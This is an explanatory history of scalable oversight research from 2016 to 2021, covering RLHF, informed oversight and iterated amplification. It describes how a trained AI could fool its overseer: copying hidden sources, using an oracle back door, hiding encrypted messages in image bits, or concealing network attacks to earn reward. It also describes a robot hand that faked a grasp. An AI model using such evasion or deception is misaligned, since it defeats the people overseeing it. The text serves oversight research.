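# Origins of the worry that AI could outrun human evaluation, 2016 to 2021

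## Training on human judgement, and four ways it can fall short

Developers train many AI systems, including everyday chatbots, partly on human judgements of their output. People rate what a model produces, and training then makes the kind of output they rated highly more likely. The method depends on the judgements being right. From 2016, a small group of researchers at a few AI companies, universities and non-profits asked what happens when people can no longer judge a model's work well. Their question grew into a field now called scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI where direct human evaluation is too costly, too slow or beyond the evaluator's ability. The evaluator, or overseer, may be one person, a group, or a person with help from AI.

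### From a reader's opinion to a reward signal

Suppose a developer wants a language model (a program that produces text) to write good analyses of whether a company can repay its debts. Nobody can write down a formula for a good analysis, but a reader can often tell a better one from a worse one. So the model writes an analysis and a reader scores it. The score is the reward signal, the number used in training to measure how good the model's output was. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring analyses more likely, and the process repeats.

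The model has to make a great many attempts, and people are slow to read them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, addressed this by training a second network, a reward model, to predict a person's judgements. They worked with video games and simulated robots, but the procedure also applies to text. Three processes run at the same time. The model produces output and learns to raise its predicted reward. A person compares pairs of outputs and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The reward model learns to match the person's choices. In the debt example, the reader would get two analyses of the same company and pick the better one.

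The reward model learns scores from readers' choices using a formula from the statistics of rankings. If it gives analysis A the score a and analysis B the score b, it predicts that the reader will prefer A with probability exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). Equal scores give A an even chance, a one-point lead gives it about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. When the reader picks A, training raises a and lowers b, and the changes are larger when the model had given that choice a lower probability. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one option is clearly better.

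This saved a lot of labour. Raters compared clips one or two seconds long, and the average comparison took them three to five seconds. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most tasks, and the raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now the usual name for training a model to produce output that people, or a model of people's ratings, score highly.

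The rater's task was easy, though. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it, and almost anyone can recognise a backflip. When raters make mistakes, the reward model learns to predict their mistaken judgements, and the main model learns to produce whatever those judgements favour. In one OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand won approval by only appearing to grasp a ball. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons throughout training kept the main model from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Fresh comparisons correct the reward model's errors in predicting the rater's judgements, but not errors in the judgements themselves.

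### Four versions of the worry

The fear that people will not judge AI output well enough covers four different situations.

1. Cost. A person could judge the output, but not often enough. A proper check of one debt analysis against the company's accounts might take three hours, and training might need a hundred thousand scores.

2. Missing knowledge. The overseer is able enough but does not know what went into the output. Perhaps the model had three sales forecasts to draw on and used the one that gave the tidiest conclusion. Nothing on the page shows that the other two existed, and a first-rate analyst could score it too highly. The informed oversight problem of 2016 is the formal statement of this version.

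3. Difficulty. The person cannot judge the output even with time. The analysis may turn on a piece of mathematics beyond the reader, who ends up scoring how convincing it sounds. To study this before models outrun everyone, researchers later proposed sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts check how well they did.

4. Withheld ability. The model knows more than training gets it to say, and nobody can tell whether it is doing its best. "Knows" is shorthand here for information in the network that could improve its output. A model might carry enough information to predict a default, and still write bland analyses because bland analyses scored well. The reader can give each page exactly the score it deserves and have no idea that a better page was possible.

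More readers, or a cheaper way of using the existing ones, would solve the problem of cost. Where readers lack knowledge, they need some record of how the model arrived at its output. Where the work is too difficult for them to judge, a stronger overseer is needed. A model could still withhold ability despite all these remedies, because readers only score what it writes.

The four problems can be hard to tell apart in practice, especially when the question is whether a judgement takes too long or is beyond the evaluator's ability. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a profile for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, used chess to illustrate both. An amateur who spends a few hours studying a stronger player's move can work through the alternatives and understand it, so judging the move is slow but possible. Against a computer that has mastered the game, the same amateur may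 criticise a move and only later find out that it was correct. At some level of play between these two opponents, extra time stops being enough, and the amateur has no obvious way to tell where that happens.

### Cost, as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" stated it

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains the best-known statement of the cost version of the worry. The paper covers accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design, and sorts them by where the design went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or may have the right one and still get bad behaviour from the learning process. Scalable oversight is a third case, in which the designer knows the correct objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, such as asking a person, but evaluation is too expensive to do often. The harm then comes from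 "bad extrapolations from limited samples".

The running example is a robot that cleans an office. It should throw away things that probably belong to nobody, such as a stray candy wrapper, and put aside things that somebody may want back, such as a stray phone. The designers can check by asking the office workers whether they have lost anything, but they can't ask after every sweep of the floor. They might really care about how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but during training they can only practically measure whether the user seems happy on seeing the office, or whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on one of these easier measures is rewarded for satisfying it, even in ways that a thorough inspection would mark down, such as covering a mess.

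The paper's main proposal was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which came largely from an earlier essay on Christiano's blog. Ordinarily an agent, the system being trained, receives reward throughout its training. In the semi-supervised setting, it sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, or complete runs at the task, but its performance on all of them still counts. These episodes can be chosen at random, but Amodei and colleagues thought it more interesting to let the agent request rewards where they would be most informative. An agent that ignored the episodes without a visible reward would learn, but very slowly. The goal is for the agent to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if it saw its reward on every episode.

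Episodes without a reward become useful once the agent has signals that predict the reward and are easier to obtain. The cleaning robot might learn that a user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection well, and later that a check for visible dirt is less reliable but even easier. It also has to learn when each signal fails. One way to do this is to train a model to predict reward and use its estimates wherever the real reward is missing, which is close to what Christiano and colleagues did a year later. The debt analyses would likewise combine a few thorough three-hour checks with a learned estimate for everything else.

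Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with very simple experiments, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes. Atari games would come next, with the agent relying on the on-screen score and only a handful of direct rewards. In a harder variant, the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one. They also mentioned two other approaches. In distant supervision, people provide general facts or rough hints about a system's decisions instead of judging each one. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent that rarely receives reward assigns subtasks to sub-agents and rewards them for completing them.

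The paper always treats evaluation as hard to do often, but possible. Amodei and colleagues wrote of limited access to the "true objective function", and all their remedies use a few good evaluations to cover many cases. Even when they discussed having people vet a robot's risky actions, the obstacle was that the actions might come too often or too fast. If the few evaluations are mistaken, semi-supervised learning will spread the mistake to other cases, and a more efficient learner will do so more efficiently. For example, they argued that a robot in this setting would avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because hiding it breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward, but that is right only if the detailed inspection includes looking under the rug.

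The approach handled the cost of human judgement well. The 2017 results are decent evidence of this, at least for tasks where a rater can tell what is good within a few seconds, but they aren't evidence about the other three ways human judgement can fall short.

### Christiano's work before 2016

The narrow focus is a little surprising, because one of the paper's authors, Christiano, had already written about a harder problem. He posted *Approval directed agents*, now on the wiki Arbital, in December 2014, while at the University of California, Berkeley. It describes a human, Hugh, and a machine, Arthur, which estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the ratings are hypothetical, Hugh can oversee many machines at once, and Arthur can assume he considers each decision for far longer than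 a real supervisor could. This addresses the limits on a supervisor's time. But Arthur only does what looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. Christiano also saw that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he did not understand them, and that a machine maximising his approval might find those actions. He had thus described the difficulty version of the problem eighteen months before "Concrete Problems". He suggested strengthening overseer and machine in step, with Arthur advising Hugh or even overseeing its own successor, an early form of what became iterated amplification.

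*Human in counterfactual loop*, a related post also on Arbital, put a figure on the saving. Each time the system needs feedback, it consults a person with some tiny probability, say 0.001%, and otherwise acts on a prediction of what the person would have said. Christiano won $50,000 to study this, as one of 37 teams that the Future of Life Institute picked from nearly 300 applicants in 2015, according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Dario Amodei sat on the review panel, as Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) notes. In his project summary, which Kumar reprinted, Christiano complained that human control becomes more expensive as AI improves, and also asked how a person could oversee "domains that are too complex for them to reason about unaided". "Concrete Problems" probably covered only the cost, and not this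 difficulty, because its authors wanted problems that were ready for experiments, and in 2016 experts could assess any model's work outside a few domains such as board games.

### The main texts and where their authors worked

Christiano moved from Berkeley to OpenAI after his PhD in 2017, later ran its language model alignment team, and by December 2021 was at the Alignment Research Center, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast.

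- December 2014: *Approval directed agents*. Christiano, UC Berkeley.
- June 2016: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané, Google Brain; John Schulman, OpenAI; Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford; Christiano, UC Berkeley.
- 2016: Taylor (2016), a research agenda with informed oversight among its eight topics. Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit.
- June 2017: "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". Christiano and Amodei, OpenAI; Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, DeepMind; with Tom Brown.
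- 2018: the papers that proposed debate and iterated amplification. OpenAI.
- November 2018: *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for learning reward functions from users' feedback. DeepMind.
- 2021: the proposal to align narrowly superhuman models. Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker.

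## The informed oversight problem of 2016

On 1 April 2016, about three months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, Christiano described on his blog the version of the worry in which the overseer lacks knowledge, and called it the informed oversight problem. He argued that even an overseer with large advantages over the model being trained could reward bad work, which would mean that finding a cleverer overseer was not enough.

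### Why a smarter overseer ought to be enough

The problem involves two agents, A, which is being trained, and B, which oversees it. A receives an input x and produces an output y. B looks at both and gives a score, which becomes A's reward. Training searches for a version of A that scores highly. In the debt example, x would be a company's accounts and y the finished analysis. U(x, y) is how good the output really is. Christiano wanted a procedure that trains A to maximise U as well as it can, at any level of ability.

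Christiano assumed that B is smarter and better informed than A, and that B is aligned, meaning that it cares about U and tries to score accordingly. These assumptions set aside the difficulty version of the worry. He cared about this case because iterated amplification, the training scheme he was developing, relies on a stronger overseer to train each new model.

There is a decent argument that such an overseer should be enough. Suppose A could write either of two analyses and isn't sure which is better. To get the higher score, it has to guess how B will rate them. If B knows everything A knows and more, A's best guess at B's score is also its best guess at the real quality of the analysis, so A does its best work by trying to maximize its score. B may still overrate one analysis and underrate another, but this does no harm as long as A can't tell which is which. Arbital's wiki page *Informed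 oversight* gives the condition as B's score being an "efficient estimate" of U relative to A, meaning that nothing A knows should help it predict B's errors.

B can be smarter and better informed than A overall and still lack some of A's information, because A may find facts while working out y that B never sees. For example, the model that kept the tidiest of three sales forecasts can predict that a reader will score its analysis too highly.

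### Copied essays and partial Sudokus

Christiano's main example was plagiarism. A has to write an original critical essay and can draw on a library. B scores the essay but can look through only a small part of the library when doing so.

Suppose the library holds 100,000 books, of which B has read 20,000 and A has opened one, picked at random. If A copies a chapter from that book, there is an 80% chance that B has never seen the chapter and takes it for A's own work. The chapter will probably score well, because a professional wrote it, and training then makes copying more likely. To catch A, B would need to find the one book A opened among the 80,000 that B hasn't read.

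B can also fail to recognize good work because it lacks knowledge. In one of Arbital's examples, A solves a Sudoku puzzle but outputs only part of its solution. The output is good if it can be extended to a full solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but the puzzle has many solutions and most of the solutions B finds don't match A's fragment, so B can't tell whether the fragment is good.

The Sudoku case is much easier to fix than the plagiarism case, because A only has to show its full solution, and doing so raises its score. A commenter on the same page pointed out that no such short proof exists when the question is whether an output is free of some hidden fault. Producing the source book proves that an essay was copied, but no comparably short proof shows that an essay is original. A could supply the proof of copying, but would lose by doing so. The commenter therefore recast the problem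 as getting A to volunteer the arguments against its own output, which is what most of the attempted solutions try to do.

### The toy model

In the plagiarism example, an overseer with enough time could read the rest of the library. Christiano meant his toy model to rule out the possibility that the problem is only one of effort. In the model, A and B can consult an oracle, which is like an enormous reference table that answers one query at a time. Work is measured only by the number of queries, and both agents can do unlimited other computation.

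In a small version of the problem, the input x is a string of 10 bits (zeros and ones), and A must output a 100-bit string y whose entry in the table begins with x. A can do this honestly by trying strings at random. Ten bits can be arranged in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, so about one string in 1,024 works and A needs about 1,024 queries. But A can also cheat with a single query, because the table has a back door. If A sends it x together with any 80-bit string z, it returns a y that is certain to work. The developers want a y found honestly, and U is low for one obtained through the back door.

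B's natural check is to look up y and see whether its entry begins with x, but honest and cheating answers both pass. To rule out cheating, B would have to try the back door with every possible z and see whether any of them returns this y. There are 2^80 possible values of z, roughly a million billion billion. Even if B can make about a billion queries, a million times as many as an honest A, its chance of finding the z that A used is only about one in a million billion. B therefore has to give honest and cheating answers the same score, and if A has any incentive to make fewer queries, training will favour cheating.

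If B could see A's queries, it would find z among them, send it to the oracle, and get y back, which would settle the matter in one query. Without that 80-bit string, B couldn't settle it even with any realistic amount of extra power.

The toy model is good evidence that an overseer's general superiority does not guarantee correct rewards, but much weaker evidence about how often an overseer gives incorrect rewards despite that superiority. The oracle has no structure for B to exploit, whereas a copied essay contains clues, such as a change of style halfway through or an odd phrase that B can search for. It is still unknown how many real tasks resemble the oracle and how many resemble the copied essay, and thought experiments can't answer that question.

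### The version in MIRI's research agenda

Later in 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) included informed oversight in its research agenda. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues credited the idea to Christiano and put it in more familiar terms, with a human judging a machine learning system. In their example, the system writes novels. It may be much less intelligent than the human, but it could copy an existing novel and disguise it with a simple rewriting scheme. A text search would then miss the copying, although anyone who compared the two books would notice it immediately. Being more intelligent than the system is therefore not enough to oversee it, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

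Their other example, which they admitted was less plausible, makes the difficulty very clear. One system generates pictures of cats, and a second, the overseer, has to make sure that the first isn't sending secret messages to a third. The first could hide messages in the lowest-order bits of each picture, which ought to be random and affect the colours too slightly for anyone to see. The first two systems both know the third's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, but neither knows the private key needed to read one. An encrypted message looks just like random bits, so the overseer, however intelligent, can't tell a clean picture from one with a message in it and has to score them all alike, as with the oracle.

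Taylor and colleagues also distinguished informed oversight from the scalable oversight problem in "Concrete Problems", which arises because human feedback is expensive. Informed oversight is a problem even when feedback is cheap, because the system is complex and "potentially deceptive". They added the possibility of deception, or at least emphasized it. Christiano's argument requires only a training process that rewards whatever scores well, and a model can learn to copy from obscure books without intending to deceive. But a system trying to mislead its overseer would look for facts the overseer lacks, which makes the problem worse in the case that worried MIRI most.

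By the agenda's standard, a solution is unsatisfactory in the long run if it works only because the system hasn't discovered some discoverable fact or thought of some strategy. This rules out the obvious answer to plagiarism, which is to run secret checks and hope the model never works out what they are.

### Reading the model, or making it explain itself

Since B could solve the toy problem by looking at A's queries, the natural remedy is to let B see how A arrived at its output. Christiano considered building models whose workings an overseer can read. But a complete record of a neural network's computation is a very long list of numbers, and B would have to know which of them show that A took its output from a book. Arbital objected that this approach ties the solution to the details of A's architecture, and asked for one that requires few assumptions about how A thinks.

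The tools of 2016 for understanding a model's decisions were also fairly basic. Some of those that Taylor and colleagues surveyed fitted a simple approximation around a single decision of an opaque system, to show which features of the input mattered most. Others kept the model simple enough for a person to inspect in full, such as a short list of rules for a medical prediction. Taylor and colleagues thought this work was a good first step, but it did not address a highly capable system that might manipulate its supervisors. Restricting developers to models that people can read in full would probably also make their systems much less capable.

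Another option is to train a separate explainer, which earns reward by telling B useful things about A's output. If the explainer sees only the essay, it must search the library, just as B would. If it can also see A's internal workings, it has to learn to interpret them, and nothing rewards A for keeping them easy to interpret. If anything, training pushes A to make them harder to interpret, because a version of A that copies will score higher if the explainer misses the copying.

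William Saunders, who wrote several responses to Christiano's post, sketched a way to study the informed oversight problem on a real network in his *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*. The agent produces a representation of some data and trains its own network to extract information from it. It can give the overseer a copy of that network as an explanation, after choosing how much random noise to add to the copy. The amount of noise measures how honest the agent is. Saunders expected the problem, until then a thought experiment, to show up in this setting.

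A simpler idea is to have A output a report with each action to help B judge it. If the action is an essay, the report might list the works the essay copies from or refers to. The report should be as informative as possible, even when it lowers the score. Christiano considered rewarding A with the sum of B's score and a bonus for how informative the report is to B.

The size of the bonus for confessing matters a great deal. Suppose B gives a copied essay 9 if it doesn't know about the copying and 1 if it does, and gives A's best original essay 6. Only a copied essay can earn the bonus, so if the bonus is more than 5, A scores higher by copying and confessing than by writing an original essay.

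| What A does | No bonus | Bonus of 2 | Bonus of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original essay | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Copies and hides it | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Copies and confesses | 1 | 3 | 21 |

A copies and keeps quiet until the bonus reaches 8, after which it copies so that it has something to confess. No bonus makes the original essay the best choice, because hidden copying always beats it. The same problem arises outside this example, where A either withholds explanations that would lose it more reward than they earn or chooses actions because there is a lot to reveal about them.

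Both failures come from adding the two rewards together, so Christiano also considered keeping them separate. A network learns from gradients, which are signals that determine how each part of it changes. The part that chooses the essay could receive gradients only from B's score, and the part that writes the report only from the bonus. This would remove both the penalty for reporting copying and the incentive to copy more in order to report it. But the choosing part still gets 9 for copying that the report misses and 1 for copying that it exposes, so over time it will move towards whatever kinds of copying the reporting part is worst at describing. The split works only if the reporting part can always expose the new kinds of copying that the choosing part adopts, and ensuring that is more or less the original problem.

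Even an AI system willing to report on its own work would need to know what to report. A list of sources exposes plagiarism but doesn't reveal messages hidden in a picture. Taylor and colleagues asked what form a report should take if the system might plagiarize, hide messages, or do something its designers never considered, but they left the question open.

### Saunders's penalty for getting caught

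In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders tried to do without the cooperation of the agent, A. He started from Jeremy Bentham's 1789 principle that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it has to be. The overseer, B, only needs a method that has a nonzero probability, however small, of detecting a forbidden action. When the method detects one, B gives A a negative reward inversely proportional to that probability.

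In the library, B could compare each essay with one book chosen at random from the 100,000. If A copied from a single book, B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching it. If undetected copying still scores 9, an original essay scores 6, and the penalty is one million, the expected penalty for copying is 1,000,000 / 100,000 = 10. Copying then scores about 9 − 10 = −1 on average, so A does better to write its own essay. The same principle works in the toy model, where B tries the back door with one random z, has a 1 in 2^80 chance of catching a cheat, and sets a penalty well above 10^24.

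This approach works better the more A understands, which fits the standard in MIRI's agenda, whereas a secret check relies on A's ignorance. But A has to understand the reward rule, which Saunders listed among his assumptions. The penalty can't affect an agent that learns purely by trial and error until the agent is caught. If A copied all 100,000 essays, B would catch it once on average, and there is about a 37% chance that B would never catch it. A single reward of minus a million among scores below ten would also be very hard to learn from. In the toy model, the agent would never experience the penalty.

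The other main assumption is that B can draw from a list that always includes evidence that would expose the fault. For plagiarism, the list is the books in the library. For deception in general, Saunders suggested sampling from a record of A's memory, or from all possible pieces of advice up to some length. Most of the advice would be gibberish that B could ignore, but he noted that some of it might convince B that a safe action was forbidden.

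The penalty also has side effects when A isn't sure whether it is breaking the rules. Suppose A can write about Shakespeare or about an obscure blog post. Critics have written so much about Shakespeare that A may repeat several of them by accident, and each repetition is another chance of being caught. A will therefore choose the blog post, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more useful. For the same reason, A will lean towards actions whose faults, if any, are hard to detect, which works against the people trying to oversee it.

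Saunders's remedy was to make the penalty for each action inversely proportional to B's chance of detecting it. A fault that B would catch one time in ten carries the same average penalty as one that B would catch one time in a million, so A has no incentive to choose one over the other. B would rarely have exact values for these chances. A low estimate would still deter A from actions it can identify as forbidden, but would remove only some of the excess caution.

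Saunders's other proposal, *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, went back to explanations and changed when they are rewarded. B scores each action before reading A's explanation of it, but remembers all earlier explanations and rewards only new information. The first time A copies from a book and explains how, it gets a high score for the essay and a bonus for the explanation. If it tries the same trick again, B recognises it and A gets neither. Each action is a separate episode, so A gains nothing by saving a trick for later. In effect, the overseer rewards each kind of deception once in order to learn about it.

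This removes the conflict that undermined the simple bonus, provided that each explanation teaches B to recognise a whole class of tricks. An explanation that identifies only one copied book leaves A another 99,999 to copy from. Saunders saw three further difficulties. A earns the bonus only once for each type of explanation, so it has little to learn from. It may also be able to carry out a trick some time before it can explain it, and until then it misbehaves undetected. Some tricks may have no explanation that generalises. This is probably the most promising of the 2016 ideas for a system whose early mistakes do little harm, but it offers no protection against a mistake that does serious harm the first time.

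### Dai's questions and the computer-security example

Christiano later added notes to a March 2016 post, saying that by the end of that year informed oversight no longer seemed the most serious problem for his approach. He seems to have meant that other problems now looked harder, not that this one had become easy. One was robust learning, which means training a model to avoid disastrous failures even on unfamiliar inputs. He was no longer sure this was possible. Another was meta-execution, in which a system breaks a task into small steps and hands them to copies of a simpler agent. He now considered this the part of his approach furthest from existing machine learning practice, and it wasn't obvious that it would work.

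In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, told Christiano in an online exchange that he had never really understood the motivation for the informed oversight problem, because he didn't see why it mattered whether an AI could create original art. He asked for an example with higher stakes.

Christiano's newer example was an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. The owner rewards the agent when no attack appears to have happened, so the agent might learn to hide attacks instead of preventing them. The owner can watch every bit that crosses the network and still learn almost nothing, since a harmless-looking sequence of bits can cause enormous damage. Unlike in the library example, where B hadn't seen the relevant book, B now sees everything that A sees but still doesn't understand it as A does. Christiano suggested that an agent meant to acquire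 resources might similarly convince its owner that he has resources when he doesn't.

Dai sensibly replied that the overseer could give a low score to any action whose rationale it doesn't understand, or ask the agent to explain. Christiano answered that this would make the agent much less useful, because some actions work well in practice even though it is very hard to find out why. An overseer that rejects them all gives up benefits that less careful developers will still get. The overseer might come to understand these actions later, but by then the agent would have found more sophisticated ones that are even harder to understand. He also doubted that anyone could sort actions by whether they understand them, because any real action has many consequences they understand and many they don't.

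This is the crux of their disagreement, and it concerns competitiveness as much as safety. Dai's rule removes most of the danger if people are willing to use only what they can follow, but it is much less attractive if the valuable part of an advanced system is what it has learned and its users haven't. Christiano explained that the agent gets ahead of the overseer because training adjusts the agent's parameters over a huge number of examples, which leaves it with a lot of knowledge about the world. The overseer can look at the same examples, but it isn't guaranteed to learn everything from them that the agent did.

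Dai objected to Christiano that people also rely on things that have worked before without knowing why. Someone defending their own network with a faulty attack detector might try several measures, find one that silences the detector, and keep using it. An overseer that makes its own decisions can therefore have the same problem. Christiano had partly conceded this, since he thought reasoning from past success was too important to leave out and could bring in the same risks. Dai said he by then understood the problem a little better but still found it less crisp than others in Christiano's programme.

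An overseer that knows everything the agent knows will probably take more resources to run than the agent. Christiano proposed using it sparingly. If it takes ten times the resources, it should score fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions. This depends on the semi-supervised learning described in "Concrete Problems", so solving the missing-knowledge problem would also require solving the resource problem.

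### Knowing everything the agent knows

In the exchange with Dai, Christiano described informed oversight as the ability to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. The 2016 post had assumed an overseer that was generally smarter and better informed than the agent. By 2019 he wanted one that was better informed than the agent on every point, a property he called ascription universality.

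The definition begins by attributing beliefs to a computation. Asking the computation what it believes is not enough, because it may be hiding something. An observer can also infer its beliefs from its behaviour. If a chess program gives up a knight, an observer who assumes it is trying to win can infer that it expects to gain something from the exchange. Christiano allowed any reasonable method of this kind, and required the overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs each method yields.

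Doing at least as well is a matter of whom an observer would trust. Write E for the observer's own expectations and E_B for the overseer's. B's beliefs dominate A's if, for any quantity X and more or less any information I about what A and B believe,

E[X | I] = E[E_B(X) | I].

Informally, B dominates A if an observer who has B's estimate would not change their mind after learning A's. Suppose B puts the chance that a company will default at 10% and A puts it at 40%. If B dominates A, the observer goes with 10%. B does not dominate A in the case of the copied essay. B rates the essay as probably original, but A has access to the book it was copied from, so any sensible observer would side with A.

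If B does dominate A, the argument for oversight holds. B rewards each action with the value of U it expects from that action. If A chooses y1 over y2, B must expect at least as much from y1. The observer trusts B over A, and over their own first impression, so they also expect y1 to be at least as good. This assumes that A always picks the action with the higher reward, but A may not do so in situations unlike its training.

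The restatement specifies what researchers would need in much more detail than how to get it. Christiano called the definition preliminary, and it depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". It also depends on who is observing. If Alice is the overseer, an observer who knows something she doesn't can't regard her as universal. An observer may also trust an overseer mistakenly. Christiano thought this was acceptable because he wanted to remove a specific reason to expect disaster, not to guarantee safety. In practice, he expected that the overseer would need to use the agent's own computation as a hint, perhaps by sharing its weights and activations (the numbers that make up the network and those it produces as it runs). This returns to the idea of letting B see A's queries, and the difficulty of reading them was still unsolved. It was also the starting point for a successor problem, which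 Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021).

An overseer could also know everything that the agent knows and still miss an attack, because the agent may not know about it either. Dai described an agent whose line of thought happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's scoring, even though the agent isn't thinking about the overseer at all. Training keeps that line of thought because it scores well. Evan Hubinger made a related criticism in *nuances with ascription universality*. A search for ways to deceive people might take place during training and leave only its results in the network, stored like entries in a table. Nobody would say that a table believes anything, so an overseer could satisfy the definition and still miss the deception. He thought the definition could also count the beliefs of whatever systems helped to create the model, which would fix the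 problem. The overseer would then have to keep up with the entire training process as well as the finished agent.

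## Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is Christiano's answer to the difficulty version of the worry, in which a person can't judge a model's work however long they take. The person stays in charge of training but gets help from several copies of the model. If this team does better work than a single copy, the model can learn from the team's answers, and the improved model then makes the team better. The team, acting as overseer, should therefore remain more capable than the model throughout training, as Christiano had assumed when he posed the informed oversight problem.

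Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* in October 2018. One of their examples was a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. A model trained to imitate human judgements of the designs would copy people's mistakes, and training one on how transit systems turned out would mean waiting about ten years for each new result. But a person can split the question into how useful each design is, what it costs and what might go wrong. They can split the cost question again into construction, maintenance and disruption. To estimate construction costs, someone can look up similar projects and ask how this one differs.

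### The training loop

In the 2018 version, the model learns to answer questions in the following way.

1. The system draws a question from a large collection, such as whether a company can repay its debts.
2. A person thinks of a subquestion that would help, such as how much cash the company will bring in next year, and puts it to the current model. After reading the answer they ask another, up to a fixed number.
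3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question, and the system records every step.
4. A second network learns from these records to imitate the person, both in choosing subquestions and in writing the final answer.
5. This network takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the model's help.
6. The model trains on these questions and their combined answers, so that it learns to produce in one go what the team produced in several steps.
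7. The improved model becomes the assistant, and the process repeats.

In practice, all of this runs at the same time. The network that imitates the person saves human time, much as the reward model did in 2017. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, so it should need far fewer examples than learning the full task would. It needs new examples throughout training because the person reacts to the model's answers, which keep changing.

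At first the model's answers are random, so the person is effectively working alone and can answer only simple questions. Once the model learns to copy those answers, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder questions, which the model then learns to answer too. The training questions must include the kinds of subquestions people ask along the way, or the model will never learn to help with them.

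In factored cognition, people solve a hard question by each handling a small part without seeing the whole. For example, a person can split a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document into questions about shorter and shorter passages, until each depends on an isolated fact. Ought, a non-profit, later tested this approach with volunteers and contractors.

### What replaces winning at Go

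The loop closely resembles expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero has a network that suggests promising moves without looking ahead. A search uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds a better move than the network did. The network is then trained to suggest the better move, which makes the next search stronger. In amplification, the person and the copies of the model take the place of the search.

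The rules of Go settle who won, which gives AlphaGo Zero an outside check on its play, but no such rule exists for a good analysis of a transit system. The person's decisions about how to split questions and combine answers take the place of the win or loss. A person who cares more about reliable buses than low construction costs will combine the answers differently, and the model learns that preference along with the facts. Christiano and colleagues wanted the model to learn what counts as a good answer while it learned how to find one.

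In a long written challenge to Christiano in 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued that this was dangerous. A Go network, for example, might find better moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Someone could train a new network to reproduce the result of a long run, run the new one for even longer, and repeat. Without a final score, nothing would show that the moves had stopped improving. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time. He thought this was good enough because he expected people to reach adequate answers eventually, even if each had only a short time to think.

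### HCH, the ideal version

HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and is the ideal that the training loop approximates. Christiano defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he first posted in January 2016. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Consulting it is like consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. Write Amplify(H, X) for a person H working with copies of a system X. HCH is then a system that satisfies

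HCH = Amplify(H, HCH),

and each round of training tries to get closer to it by making the new model imitate a team that uses the old one:

X_(n+1) ≈ Amplify(H, X_n).

If every Hugh passed his question on unchanged, nobody would do any work. One commenter on the post used the example of proving a mathematical conjecture to explain how the tree could finish. The Hugh at the top can't prove the conjecture but could if he had three smaller results, so he gives one to each of three copies. They do the same until some copy receives a result it can prove, and the proofs travel back up. If questions can be passed in a circle, more than one system may satisfy the definition. Another commenter worried about a "universal answer" that brainwashes each reader into repeating it. Christiano accepted that if such bad solutions exist, somebody has to rule them out.

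Christiano thought HCH was the best way he had to define a person's enlightened judgement precisely, although it had plenty of problems. People disagree about how much it could work out. A commenter asked him about a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could refer to material without copying it out, but said most people were less optimistic. The tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years, but the commenter replied that one day isn't enough for a person to become fluent even in calculus.

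### Why distillation matters

Distillation means training one fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower system, and amplification would be impractical without it. If each person asks five subquestions and the tree goes down six levels, the lowest level alone has 5^6 = 15,625 questions, and the whole tree needs 19,531 people. At fifteen minutes each, they would spend almost 4,900 hours answering the original question.

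With distillation, the person at the top asks the model five subquestions, and the model answers each in one call, so nobody has to build the full tree. If training has worked, each answer is about as good as one from a five-level tree, because every earlier round taught the model to do the work of one more level.

The finished model doesn't have to reason as the tree would. Training uses the person's steps to produce good answers and then discards them, so the model may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues counted this freedom as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than solving it whole. This freedom also means that people can't check the model's reasoning by looking through the tree.

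### Can people split hard questions into easy ones?

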